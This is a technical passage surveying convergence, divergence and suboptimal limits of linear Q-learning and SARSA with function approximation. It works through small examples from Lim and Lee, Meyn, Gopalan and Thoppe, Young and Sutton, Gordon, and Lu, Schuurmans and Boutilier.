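Linear Q-learning has the same threshold. Its update is α(2γ − 1)θ from the first state and 2α(2γ − 2)θ from the second, for an average of α(3γ − 2.5)θ. At γ = 0.9 the average is 0.2αθ, so any non-zero weight grows. The first state causes the growth, because its target is 1.8θ while its estimate is θ. An agent acting in this environment would leave the first state after one step and never return. With data from the second state alone, the average update is −4α(1 − γ)θ, and the weight converges to zero.

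Neither state offers a choice, so divergence does not harm the policy here. With a choice, the harm depends on the direction in which θ diverges. Suppose a third state has two actions. Declining gives a reward of 0.1 and ends the episode, while entering gives no reward and leads to the first state. Entering has feature 1 on the same weight θ, and declining has its own weight, which converges to 0.1. If the three state-action pairs that share θ are equally common, the average update is proportional to (7γ − 6)θ, so θ still diverges at γ = 0.9. If θ starts positive, entering eventually looks better than declining, and the greedy policy misses the reward of 0.1. If θ starts negative, it falls without limit, and the greedy policy is optimal.

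### Conditions on the data and features

Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro gave the first well-known sufficient condition in 2008. It compares the features of the actions in the data with the features of greedy actions. Zaiwei Chen and coauthors used a closely related version in 2022, which requires for every non-zero weight vector w that

γ² · E[ max over a of (φ(s,a)·w)² ] < E[ (φ(s,a)·w)² ]

The right side averages over the behaviour policy's states and actions, and the left side takes the largest value in each of those states.

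To see why this is enough, let w be the difference between the current weights and a solution. The average update changes the squared length of w at a rate proportional to

γ · E[ (φ(s,a)·w) · D(s') ] − E[ (φ(s,a)·w)² ]

where D(s') is the difference between the two estimates of the next state's value. D(s') is at most the largest |φ(s',b)·w| over actions b. Next states have the same distribution as states in the long run, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the condition make the whole expression negative. The distance to the solution therefore keeps shrinking.

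The condition is hard to satisfy because it must hold for every w. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) observes that the behaviour policy typically has to be close to optimal in some sense, and someone who already has such a policy has less need of Q-learning. The condition can also fail where Q-learning is known to converge. In a one-state lookup table with two actions, choosing a w that is non-zero for just one action shows that this action's share of the data must exceed γ². The same is true of the other action, and the two shares cannot both exceed one half, so the condition fails for any γ above about 0.71.

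#### Diagonal dominance

Lim and Lee found a condition that covers lookup tables. Let M be the d × d matrix

M = E[ φ(s,a) · (γφ(s',a') − φ(s,a))ᵀ ]

where a' is the action of a greedy policy. Within a greedy region, the average update is Mθ plus a constant. The condition is that in every row of M, the diagonal entry is negative and larger in size than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries, for every greedy policy that the features can express.

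When two weight vectors both follow the average update, the diagonal entry shrinks their difference in the coordinate where they differ most. The other coordinates differ by no more and have too little influence on the update to offset this, so the largest difference always shrinks. If the step sizes are suitable and a fixed behaviour policy covers all state-action pairs, the projected equation has a unique solution and linear Q-learning converges to it with probability one.

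For a lookup table, the condition always holds because the diagonal entry in each row exceeds the others combined, in absolute value, by 1 − γ times that pair's share of the data. In the two-state example, M is the single number 3γ − 2.5, so the condition holds exactly when γ < 5/6. The condition becomes harder to satisfy with more features because the rows get longer.

#### Switching systems

Lee and Lim's analysis allows the difference to grow for a few steps as long as it shrinks in the long run. They study the averaged algorithm with a constant step size α. If two weight vectors differ by w, one update turns the difference into Bw, where

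B = I − αΣ + αγ · E[ φ(s,a) φ(s',μ)ᵀ ]

Here, I is the identity matrix and φ(s',μ) is the average feature vector in the next state s' under some policy μ. This works because the difference between two maxima is a weighted average of the differences for individual actions. The policy μ can change at every step, so the algorithm behaves like a system that switches between matrices.

The joint spectral radius of these matrices is the highest long-run growth rate per step that any sequence of them can produce. If it is below 1, the projected equation has a unique solution and the averaged algorithm converges to it exponentially fast. The matrices for deterministic policies determine the radius, but there is one for each such policy. Lee and Lim's example has three states and two actions, so there are eight matrices. With 100 states and two actions, there would be 2^100.

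The condition is also stricter than necessary, because it covers sequences of matrices that Q-learning never produces. In one of their examples, a single state has two actions with features 1 and −2 and no rewards. One matrix multiplies the weight by 0.397 and the other by −1.304, so always applying the second would make the weight diverge. But Q-learning applies the second matrix only to negative weights, which makes them positive. After that it applies only the first matrix, so the weight converges to zero.

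Fitted Q-iteration can also diverge where Q-learning converges. In another example, two states have features 1 and −10, both states lead to the second, and 99 per cent of the data come from the first. With γ = 0.9, each round of fitted Q-iteration multiplies the weight by about −4, while Q-learning with a step size of 0.1 reaches the correct weight of zero in one step, averaged over the data. Lim and Lee also give an example with two features in which fitted Q-iteration converges and Q-learning does not.

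#### Convergence to the worst policy

The one-state problem with features 1 and 1.01 satisfies all of these conditions, so the theorems guarantee convergence, but the greedy policy at the limit always takes the worse action. The conditions constrain the features, transitions and data but not the rewards, which also affect how good a policy is.

### Modified algorithms and the bias they add

#### Regularisation

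Regularised Q-learning subtracts αηθ from the weights at each update, which pulls them towards zero. A large enough η always makes Lim and Lee's condition hold. If no feature exceeds 1/√d in size, η > 3 is enough. Lim and Lee prove convergence without the further assumptions about features that earlier proofs needed.

Regularisation changes the equation that the algorithm solves. With one state, one action, feature 1, reward 1 and γ = 0.9, the solution is 1/(0.1 + η), where η is the regularisation coefficient. This is 10 without regularisation and about 0.32 for η = 3.

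Regularisation can change the greedy policy because it shrinks estimates more where there is less data, rather than shrinking them all by the same factor. Suppose a lookup table for the one-state problem with rewards 1 and 0.9 gets 10 per cent of its data from A and 90 per cent from B. With η = 0.01, the estimates converge to 7.54 for A and 8.1 for B, so the greedy policy takes B and loses 1 in total. Without regularisation, the same algorithm converges to Q*.

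#### Target networks

A target network doesn't prevent divergence in the two-state example, where fitted Q-iteration also diverges. Meyn (2023) points out in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* that if the algorithm converges with vanishing step sizes, the limit solves the projected Bellman equation with or without a target network.

Some convergence proofs therefore combine target networks with regularisation, or with truncation, which clips the estimates. Regularisation and truncation both change the equation that the algorithm solves. According to *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (Carvalho, Santos and Melo, 2023), earlier variants that converge under general conditions have biased limits that lack good performance guarantees.

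#### Multi-step backups

Carvalho and colleagues' own method applies the Bellman operator n times before each fit. Q* is still the fixed point, and the backup now shrinks the largest difference by γⁿ. A fit can enlarge differences only by a fixed factor, so the combination is a contraction once n is large enough. The root-mean-square distance between its solution and Q* is at most

1/(1 − Kγⁿ)

times the distance from Q* to the best linear fit. K is the squared length of the longest feature vector, divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ and by the smallest share of the data that any pair has.

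In the two-state example each fit multiplies the weight by 1.2γⁿ. At γ = 0.9 this factor first falls below 1 at n = 2, where it is 0.972. In the experiment by Carvalho and colleagues, with a step size of 0.01, the estimates reached the true values only for n ≥ 4. The theorem's guarantee starts only at n = 12, because K is 3.2 here. In larger problems K is at least the number of state-action pairs, so with a million pairs and γ = 0.99 the guarantee needs n ≥ 1,375.

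Each target also requires searching over all sequences of n actions, which needs a simulator or a learned model. When transitions are random, simulating each sequence once overestimates the backup, because the maximum of several noisy outcomes is on average higher than the maximum of their means.

As n grows, the solution approaches the best least-squares fit to Q*, so this method removes bias rather than adding it. The greedy policy for the best fit can still be bad. For example, if two actions have features 1 and 1.01 and the second action is worse, every positive weight ranks the second action first, including the weight that fits Q* best.

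### Exploration that keeps the weights bounded

Divergence in the two-state example depended on data that no policy would produce. If the agent's own behaviour is nearly greedy, the actions in the data resemble the actions in the targets. Let m be the root-mean-square estimate over the data. For an exactly greedy agent in its long-run distribution, the targets' next-state estimates have the same root-mean-square size m, so the average update changes the squared length of θ at a rate proportional to at most

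m · ( r_max − (1 − γ)m )

where r_max is the largest reward in absolute value. Once m exceeds r_max/(1 − γ), the weights shrink.

The difficulty is that a greedy policy never tries other actions and changes abruptly at the boundaries between greedy regions. Meyn solved both problems with a smoothed policy, the tamed Gibbs policy. With a small probability ε the agent explores at random. Otherwise it chooses action a with probability proportional to

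exp( κ · φ(s,a)·θ / ‖θ‖ )

where κ is a large constant and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ (the formula changes when θ is short). Dividing by ‖θ‖ means that the policy depends only on the direction of θ, so it does not become more abrupt as the weights grow.

Under mild conditions, for small enough ε and large enough κ, the weights eventually stay within a fixed bound with probability one. The projected Bellman equation, with data from this policy, also has at least one solution. Existence had been an open question outside a few special cases. Meyn left open whether the algorithm converges to a solution.

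Liu, Xie and Zhang added a rate in 2025. With step sizes α/(t + t₀), the expected squared length of the weights after t steps is at most

B₁‖θ₀‖² / (t + t₀)^(B₂α) + B₃

where B₁, B₂ and B₃ are constants. The influence of the starting weights θ₀ dies out, but B₃ does not shrink with more data. For a lookup table with similar exploration, they prove that the expected squared error itself goes to zero. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to almost-sure rates and high-probability bounds, again for convergence to a bounded set. They consider boundedness usually the best one can hope for without strong assumptions about the problem.

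Like Gordon's bound for SARSA, these theorems do not rule out any policy. The constants in the 2025 bound depend on the rewards only through the largest absolute reward. Reversing the sign of every reward therefore does not change the bound, although it makes the best policy the worst. The threshold r_max/(1 − γ) is also the largest value any policy could have, so estimates of that size do not show which action is better.

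### Two stable solutions when Q* is linear

Mehta and Meyn prove that Q-learning with a single weight and tamed Gibbs exploration converges to one of finitely many solutions. With two weights, the theory does not rule out endless cycles. They also prove that several stable solutions can exist even when Q* is exactly linear in the features.

Their numerical example has two states, 0 and 1, two actions, also 0 and 1, and γ = 0.75. The agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. One feature is Q* itself, and the other is the optimal Q-function for a different set of costs:

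| State | Action | Real cost | Cost behind the other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.03 | 4.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.34 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The optimal policy always takes action 1. For the other costs, the best policy takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, which are the two state-action pairs where the costs agree. An agent following this policy therefore sees nothing that contradicts the second feature. With κ = 20 and ε = 0.001, it explores about once in a thousand steps, too rarely to move the weights away.

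There are then two stable solutions, one at weights (1, 0), which gives Q*, and the other at about (0.008, 0.994). Starting in state 0, the optimal policy has a total discounted cost of 2.92, and the greedy policy at the other solution has 6.56. Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from the same starting weights, chosen so that about half the runs would end near each solution.

With purely random actions in training, Q* is the only solution, and the average update leads to it from any starting point. Mehta and Meyn have no theory that explains this success, and a fixed behaviour policy caused divergence in the earlier examples. They suggest training many times, estimating the cost of each resulting policy by simulation and keeping the best. The squared Bellman residual also has two local minima in this example under the same nearly greedy exploration, so minimising it instead doesn't help.

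### Reachable and unreachable solutions

A small change in the exploration rate can also change which solutions exist. Lim and Lee study a problem with one state, two actions with features 0.5 and 1, and γ = 0.99. The behaviour policy takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and the other action with probability ε. Let the rewards be −0.78 for the first action and −0.1 for the second. Always taking the second action is optimal and has value −10, while always taking the first has value −78.

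For negative θ, the first action has the higher estimate. This region always contains a solution, which attracts nearby weights. When ε is below about 0.04, it is the only solution, so Q-learning converges to it, and the greedy policy loses 68.

When ε is above 0.04, a solution with positive θ appears. At ε = 0.1 it is θ ≈ 8.3, and its greedy policy takes the second action, which is optimal. Q-learning cannot converge to this solution because the average update for positive θ is proportional to 0.0155θ − 0.129. Weights slightly below 8.3 therefore fall until they reach the bad solution, and weights slightly above it grow without limit. The greedy policy of the diverging run is optimal at every step. The estimates at θ ≈ 8.3 are also far from the true values, since they are positive and every reward is negative.

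Q-learning can also converge to a suboptimal solution when the behaviour policy is fixed. Another of Lim and Lee's examples has two states, two actions and two features, and the equation has two solutions. Q-learning converges to one of them from nearby weights because the greedy policy there satisfies their diagonal-dominance condition. That policy is suboptimal, although the greedy policy at the other solution is optimal.

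If the targets also use the ε-greedy policy, as in SARSA, there may be no solution. With features 0.45 and 0.79 and rewards 0.5 and −0.78, no solution exists when the agent takes the non-greedy action with probability below about 0.27. The weights then cannot settle, which is the chattering that Sutton asked about.

### State aggregation, where convergence bounds the loss

State aggregation satisfies Lim and Lee's condition, by the same calculation as for a lookup table. Linear Q-learning therefore converges under a fixed behaviour policy that visits every group, and in this case there is also a guarantee about the policy derived from the limit.

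Suppose some Q-function with one value per group and action is within Δ of Q* everywhere. The values of Q* within a group then differ by at most 2Δ, so replacing them with their average moves none by more than 2Δ. Backing up and averaging is a contraction with factor γ in the maximum norm. The distance D between the limit and Q* therefore satisfies D ≤ γD + 2Δ, so D ≤ 2Δ/(1−γ). The bound of 2ε/(1−γ) on the greedy policy's loss then gives

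loss ≤ 4Δ/(1−γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.4.

Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* studies how this bound depends on the weights in the fit, which set how much each state counts in its group's average. The analysis uses state values and a one-step look-ahead, which multiplies the bound by γ. Δ is now the error of the best grouped estimate of V*. For any fixed weights that cover every group, the loss is at most 4γΔ/(1−γ)². With equal weights for all states, no smaller bound holds in general.

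The bound is much smaller if each state counts according to how often the resulting policy visits it in the long run:

| Weights in the fit | Does the iteration converge? | Bound on the loss | γ = 0.9, Δ = 0.05 | γ = 0.99, Δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Yes | 4γΔ/(1−γ)² in every state | 18 | 1,980 |
| The resulting policy's own visits | No guarantee | 2γΔ/(1−γ) on average over its visits | 0.9 | 9.9 |

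Van Roy (2006) gives the proof in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*. Replacing values with their group averages does not change the overall average if both averages use the same weights. If those weights are the policy's long-run visit frequencies, the estimate equals the policy's true value on average over the states it visits. The estimate therefore cannot overstate the policy's value on average, and the policy's average loss is at most the look-ahead error, γ · 2Δ/(1−γ).

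An example from the same paper, with γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.05, shows how equal weights fail. State 1 gives reward 0 and leads back to itself. In state 2, the agent can move to state 1 with reward 0 or stay with reward −1.7 per step. Many other states are grouped with state 1, and each gives reward −0.1 and leads to state 1. The same number are grouped with state 2, and each gives reward 0.1 and leads to state 2.

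With equal weights, the other states dominate both averages. The first group's estimate is close to −0.1/(1−γ) = −1, and the second group's is close to 1. From state 2, moving looks worth about −0.9 and staying looks worth about −1.7 + 0.9 = −0.8, so the agent stays forever and loses a discounted total of 17. An agent that follows its own policy spends almost all its time in states 1 and 2. If states are weighted by how often it visits them, both estimates are close to zero, and the agent moves to state 1, which is optimal.

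The better bound holds only at a solution, which may not exist when the policy is greedy. Van Roy proves that a solution exists when the agent uses a softmax exploration policy, which adds a small exploration term to the bound. No known algorithm is guaranteed to find that solution. Temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimates from the states that the agent visits, satisfies the better bound if it converges, but nobody has proved that it converges.

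Van Roy also left open whether these results extend to general linear features. The argument for fixed weights requires that the fit never increase the largest difference, but least squares on arbitrary features can increase it, as the two-state example shows.

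## Small worked cases that settle on bad policies

An agent that learns from its own experience weights each state by how often the agent visits it. In Van Roy's example with two groups of states, this weighting led to the optimal action, while equal weights led to a loss of 17. But in several problems small enough to solve by hand, learning this way produces a bad policy or one that never stops changing.

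### The same rewards in three orders

Young and Sutton built three problems with five states, A to E. Every episode starts in A, where the agent goes left to B or right to C for no reward. B leads to D and C leads to E, and then the episode ends. Rewards are not discounted. The left path gives rewards of 1 and −1 in some order, totaling 0. The right path gives 3 and −1 in some order, totaling 2, so going right is always optimal.

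The value estimates use state aggregation, with one weight for A, one shared by B and E, and one shared by C and D. Approximate policy iteration fits these weights to the true values of the current policy, counting each state in proportion to how often that policy visits it. It then switches to the greedy policy, which compares the estimates for B and C when the agent is in A.

Suppose the current policy goes right with probability ρ. It visits B in a share 1−ρ of episodes and E in a share ρ, so the least-squares fit for their common weight is the weighted average of their true values v(B) and v(E). The same holds for C and D:

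estimate for B = (1−ρ)·v(B) + ρ·v(E)

estimate for C = ρ·v(C) + (1−ρ)·v(D)

In all three problems, v(B) = 0 and v(C) = 2. The values of D and E are the last rewards on their paths, so they depend on the order of the rewards.

| | Oscillating | Two outcomes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards on the left path | −1, then 1 | 1, then −1 | 1, then −1 |
| Rewards on the right path | −1, then 3 | 3, then −1 | −1, then 3 |
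| Estimate for B | 3ρ | −ρ | 3ρ |
| Estimate for C | 1 + ρ | 3ρ − 1 | 3ρ − 1 |
| Greedy policy goes left if | ρ > 1/2 | ρ ≤ 1/4 | always |

In the oscillating problem, an agent that always goes left estimates 0 for B and 1 for C, so it switches to the right. It then estimates 3 for B and 2 for C and switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. In the problem with two outcomes, each policy looks better than the other under its own estimates, so the agent keeps whichever one the first greedy step selects. In the worst case, the estimate for B exceeds the estimate for C by 1 for every ρ. The algorithm moves to the left path after one round and stays there, even if it starts with the optimal policy.

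The features can express the optimal policy, and they can represent each deterministic policy's values exactly in the states that the policy visits, since each path has three states with three separate weights. But the greedy step in A also depends on the value of the path the agent doesn't take. When the agent always goes left in the worst-case problem, the estimate for C comes entirely from D, which is worth −1. C is worth 2, so its estimate is too low by 3, and the agent never collects the data that would correct it.

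Spreading the data more evenly would not help here. With ρ = 1/2 the estimates are 1.5 for B and 0.5 for C, so going left still looks better. A fit that counted only B and C would give the correct values of 0 and 2, but no policy produces data weighted that way, because every policy visits D as often as B and E as often as C.

These cases are consistent with the general bounds. Within each group in the worst-case problem the optimal values differ by 3, so every grouped estimate is off by at least 1.5 somewhere, which is enough to hide a difference of 2 between two actions. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives two bounds for policy iteration when every evaluation is within δ of the true values in all states. The loss is eventually at most 2γδ/(1−γ)² in general, and at most 2γδ/(1−γ) if the policies converge to a single one. With γ = 0.9 and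 δ = 0.05, these are 9 and 0.9, so convergence helps when δ is small. In the worst-case problem the policy converges and its estimates are exact in every state it visits, but δ is 3 because it also covers C and E, which the policy never visits.

### Bootstrapping, gradual learning and neural networks

The version of approximate policy iteration described above fits true values, so its failures cannot come from bootstrapping (using current estimates as targets). Young and Sutton proved that adding bootstrapping does not remove them. Their result applies if, for every deterministic policy, exactly one weight vector reproduces the policy's values in the states it visits. With linear features, approximate value iteration that weights states by how often the current policy visits them then has the same fixed points as approximate policy iteration. The three problems satisfy this condition, so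 value iteration has no fixed point in the first, two in the second, and one in the third, the inferior policy.

Standard algorithms change their estimates and policies gradually, which might have prevented these failures. Young and Sutton tested this with Q-learning, using ε = 0.05, and two actor-critic methods, which learn a softmax policy alongside a value function. They ran each method 30 times. In the worst-case problem, all three methods consistently converged to the worse policy. Q-learning moved towards the better policy at first, then dropped to the worse one as its estimates became more accurate. In the problem with two outcomes, some runs of each method ended at one policy and some at the other, and some runs of one actor-critic method seemed to reach neither.

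In the oscillating problem, Q-learning kept switching, but the actor-critic methods settled on a random policy that made the estimates for B and C about equal. The estimates are equal when 3ρ = 1 + ρ, or ρ = 1/2, so this policy earns 1 on average, halfway between the rewards of the good and bad paths.

Young and Sutton contrast these methods with policy-gradient learning from complete returns, which follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the policy's expected return. The best expressible policy is always a fixed point of that method, but the method may also have worse local optima, and its gradient estimates are noisy.

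They also trained a DQN on versions of the three problems in which each state is a random number from its own interval, so no two states look the same. A network with four hidden units learned a good policy in all three, though very slowly in the worst-case problem. A network with only two hidden units has to trade accuracy on one path against accuracy on the other. In the worst-case problem, 23 of its 30 runs converged to the inferior policy, and the other 7 kept switching between policies. In the problem with two outcomes, many runs first approached the inferior policy, but all of them eventually found the better one.

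### Joining the greedy regions

Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, a paper later revised as *Does DQN Learn?*, worked out all the possible long-run behaviours of linear Q-learning and SARSA with ε-greedy exploration. Inside a greedy region the data distribution is constant, so the average update is linear in the weights:

f(θ) = b − Aθ

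A and b are the averages that LSTDQ computes, taken over the states and actions that the region's ε-greedy policy visits. The next action in A is greedy for Q-learning and ε-greedy for SARSA. If the agent kept this policy forever, the weights would typically converge to A⁻¹b, which Gopalan and Thoppe call the landmark of the region. The landmark can lie outside its region, and A and b change abruptly at every border between regions.

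Convergence proofs often replace the algorithm with a differential equation in which the weights move continuously at velocity f(θ). If f has jumps, that equation may have no solution. For example, a single weight might move at velocity −1 when it is positive and +1 otherwise. With shrinking steps the weight converges to zero, but the differential equation has no solution that starts at zero, because the velocity is +1 there and −1 immediately to the right.

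A differential inclusion solves this by allowing a set of velocities at each point. Inside a greedy region the set contains only f(θ), and on a border it contains every weighted average of the velocities from the neighbouring regions. In the example, the set at zero is the interval from −1 to 1. This includes a velocity of 0, so the weight can stay at zero.

The main theorem assumes that the features are linearly independent, that each ε-greedy policy induces a Markov chain with a unique long-run distribution, and that the step sizes shrink at the usual rate. It covers idealised versions of the target network and the replay buffer, which stores recent transitions and samples from them. With probability one, every run whose weights stay bounded converges to a connected invariant set of the inclusion. Within this set, any point can reach any other by following solutions and making arbitrarily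 small jumps. The set can be a single landmark, a point on a border or a cycle.

The inclusion does not contain the replay buffer length, the target network refresh rate or the step sizes. Tuning them therefore cannot add or remove possible limits, but it can change which limit a particular run reaches.

With a lookup table, the largest error in the Q-function shrinks along every solution, even when the solution crosses a border, so Q* is the only possible limit. With general features, no quantity is available that always shrinks like this, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a good policy rather than a bad one.

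### Three outcomes from one starting point

One of Gopalan and Thoppe's examples has two states, two actions and γ = 0.9. Its first feature is Q*, so the weights (1, 0) represent Q* exactly.

| State and action | Reward | Probability that the next state is 1 | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action 1 | −0.031 | 0.380 | (1.919, 0.112) |
| State 1, action 2 | 0.785 | 0.124 | (2.581, −0.659) |
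| State 2, action 1 | −0.282 | 0.786 | (1.912, 1.679) |
| State 2, action 2 | −0.418 | 0.426 | (1.560, −0.168) |

The optimal policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2. Gopalan and Thoppe ran a linear version of DQN three times from the same initial weights, for which the greedy policy was optimal. One run converged to Q*, one converged to a suboptimal policy, and one oscillated between two suboptimal policies.

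The landmarks explain all three. With ε = 0.05, the numbers above give the following values and landmarks for Q-learning.

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value from state 1 | Landmark | Greedy policy at the landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.58 | (1, 0) | the same |
| 2 | 2 | 0.39 | (0.23, −0.59) | the same |
| 1 | 1 | −1.34 | (−0.61, −0.14) | 1 in state 1, 2 in state 2 |
| 1 | 2 | −2.38 | (−1.18, 0.69) | 1 in state 1, 1 in state 2 |

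The landmarks in the first two rows lie in their own regions, so the weights can settle at either. The policy in the second row is suboptimal, but once the weights settle at its landmark, the average update keeps them there. The last two policies have landmarks in each other's regions. Near the border between these regions, the average update on each side points toward the other side, so the weights slide along the border until the two updates cancel, at about (−1.07, 0.20). The agent then alternates between these two policies, which are the two worst of the four, and follows the worst one about nine-tenths of the time.

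Without sampling noise, a run that starts in the optimal policy's region can reach only Q* or the landmark in the second row. Only noise can carry such a run to the oscillation, and the noise is large early on because the first step sizes are 2, 1 and 2/3. Later steps are too small for the run to escape, so more data doesn't fix a run that has gone wrong.

As in Mehta and Meyn's example, Q* is exactly linear here but is not the only possible limit.

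### A problem that always ends at the worst policy

In another of Gopalan and Thoppe's two-state examples, with γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, the only possible limit is the worst policy.

| State and action | Reward | Probability that the next state is 1 | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action 1 | −0.599 | 0.355 | (0.985, 0.951) |
| State 1, action 2 | −1.427 | 0.820 | (0.395, 1.078) |
| State 2, action 1 | 0.658 | 0.598 | (−0.904, 1.276) |
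| State 2, action 2 | 0.300 | 0.288 | (0.063, 1.214) |

Always taking action 1 is optimal, with a value of −0.34 from state 1. The worst policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2, and is worth −4.36. Computing the four landmarks as before shows that all of them lie in the greedy region of this worst policy:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value from state 1 | Landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
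| 1 | 1 | −0.34 | (−0.56, 0.10) |
| 1 | 2 | −0.56 | (−0.85, 0.17) |
| 2 | 2 | −4.16 | (−3.19, −1.72) |
| 2 | 1 | −4.36 | (−2.05, −2.75) |

Whichever policy the agent follows, the worst policy is greedy with respect to the estimates fitted to its data. The cause is the same as in the five-state problems. An agent that follows the optimal policy takes action 2 in state 1 only when it explores, so that pair makes up about 2 per cent of the data. The two weights mainly fit the other pairs, so at the landmark the estimate for action 2 in state 1 is −0.11, although its optimal value is −1.54. The estimate for action 1 is lower, at −0.45, so the agent switches to action 2.

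After the switch, action 1 in state 1 is rare, at about 4 per cent of the data. At the worst policy's landmark, action 1 is estimated at −4.63 and action 2 at −3.78. But taking action 1 once and then returning to the worst policy is actually worth −2.66, against −4.36 for action 2. The features can express the optimal policy, but the region of weights where that policy is greedy is a wedge only about 8 degrees wide, and it contains no landmark.

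### Chattering in SARSA

The behaviour that prompted Sutton's question also appears in a very small example. Gordon described the example in a 1996 internal report, and *On the Chattering of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) uses it for its experiments. The agent starts each episode by choosing between two actions that give no reward. One leads to a state that gives a reward of −1, the other to a state that gives −2, and then the episode ends. Each of the two actions has its own weight, but the two later states share one.

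Under any fixed policy that explores, the estimates for both actions converge to the shared weight, because each action's target is that weight. With ε = 0.1, the greedy action has probability 0.95. If the better action is greedy, all three weights approach −1.05. If the worse action is greedy, they approach −1.95. Both limits lie on the border between the two greedy regions, where the actions are tied, so small random fluctuations determine which action is greedy next.

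The differential inclusion for this example allows the weights to rest at any point where all three equal the same number between −1.95 and −1.05. On this segment, the average updates for the two policies point in opposite directions, so some mixture of them cancels. The inclusion therefore allows every mixture of the two policies, from nearly always taking the better action to nearly always taking the worse one. According to Zhang and colleagues, Gordon found that a smaller discount factor or a decaying step size slows the chattering but doesn't stop it.

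Bertsekas calls it "chattering" when the weights converge to a border while the policy keeps changing, and "policy oscillation" when the policies repeat in cycles, usually along with the weights. He warns that these policies are not guaranteed to be good, and that there is often no way to check how they compare with the optimal one.

Gordon suggested that the 2000 bound on SARSA's weights might be made much tighter when only a few policies are ever greedy after an initial period. The example with two actions has only two policies, but even the smallest region containing both solutions includes weights that favour the worse action.

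#### Smoother action choice

A softmax policy changes smoothly with the weights and is nearly greedy when the temperature is near zero. Zhang and colleagues found that SARSA chattered in Gordon's example at a temperature of 0.01. At the same temperature, the chattering disappeared when they multiplied all rewards by 0.1. When they multiplied the rewards by 4 instead, the weights chattered but did not diverge. Each result comes from a single run, because averaging runs can cancel out their peaks and troughs.

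Scaling the rewards and initial weights by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the temperature tenfold, because a softmax depends only on the estimates divided by the temperature, and SARSA's estimates scale with the rewards. Either change makes the policy less sensitive to small differences between estimates.

Smoothing stops the chattering here, but the resulting policy is no better than choosing at random. The features cannot distinguish the two later states, so SARSA cannot learn which action is better. At any fixed point the two actions have equal estimates, so a softmax policy chooses each half the time and earns −1.5 on average. An ε-greedy agent that had settled on the better action would earn −1.05.

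Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound for a version of SARSA that projects the weights back into a large ball after every update. Let L be proportional to the largest reward times the policy's sensitivity to the weights. If L is below 1, the weights converge on average to a region around a particular solution. The region's radius is proportional to L/(1−L) and roughly to the radius of the ball, so when L is small the region is only a small part of the ball. Earlier proofs of convergence to a single point required the policy to be insensitive to the weights, however small the rewards. Like Gordon's bound, the theorem concerns only the size of the weights.

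### Values that no expressible policy can earn

The failures described so far involve data that change with the policy, but Q-learning can also miss the best expressible policy when the agent picks its actions completely at random. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) traces this to delusional bias. The maximum in the Q-learning target assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state. When features are limited, there may be no single weight vector that makes all of these assumed choices greedy at once. The targets then contain values that no expressible policy can achieve.

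Their main example has four states in a row and no discounting. Action 2 moves from each state to the next, and in state 4 it gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Action 1 ends the episode, except that in state 1 it gives a reward of 0.3 and then moves to state 4 with probability 0.1, otherwise ending the episode. The linear approximation has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂.

| State | Estimate for action 1 | Estimate for action 2 |
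|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ₂ | 0.8 θ₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 θ₁ |
| 3 | 0 | −θ₁ |
| 4 | θ₂ | −θ₁ |

Taking action 2 throughout would earn 2, but no greedy policy can do this because action 2 is greedy in state 2 only if θ₁ is positive, and in state 3 only if θ₁ is negative. The best expressible policy takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 4, for an expected return of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The weights (−2, 0.5) produce this policy and give the correct value for both choices.

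Q-learning does not stay at these weights. The target for action 2 in state 2 is the highest estimate in state 3, which is 2, but the estimate for action 2 in state 2 is −1.6, so the update raises θ₁. The update for action 2 in state 1 also raises θ₁, since its target is 0 and its estimate is −1.6. Raising θ₁ lowers the estimate for action 2 in state 3, which was the source of the high target. With both actions equally likely in the data, the weights converge to about (−0.235, 0.279). In state 4 the estimates are then 0.279 for action 1 and 0.235 for action 2, so the greedy policy earns 0.3, ending the episode without collecting the reward of 2.

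When Lu and colleagues removed the inconsistent backups from this example, Q-learning converged to the best expressible policy, so they attribute the loss to the conflict between targets rather than to approximation error. In other examples, the same conflict causes divergence, or makes a policy trained without discounting worse than one trained on immediate reward alone, even when both are evaluated without discounting.

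#### Policy-consistent backups

Policy-class value iteration fixes this by recording which choices each value depends on. It divides the weight space into sets and keeps a separate value for each set at every state-action pair. Each value is valid only for the greedy policies of the weights in its set. When the algorithm backs up a value, it intersects the sets attached to the next states' values and drops any intersection that is empty. With linear features, checking whether an intersection is empty means finding out whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution, which a computer can do quickly. The algorithm takes a maximum only at the end, when it picks the set with the highest value at the starting state.

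Lu and colleagues proved that this procedure converges and returns the best policy the features can express. A version called policy-class Q-learning, which learns from sampled transitions, has the same guarantee when it keeps a table of values for each set. In the four-state example, a variant that fits a linear function to each set ended with eight sets. The best set had weights of about (−2, 0.5) and the optimal expressible policy.

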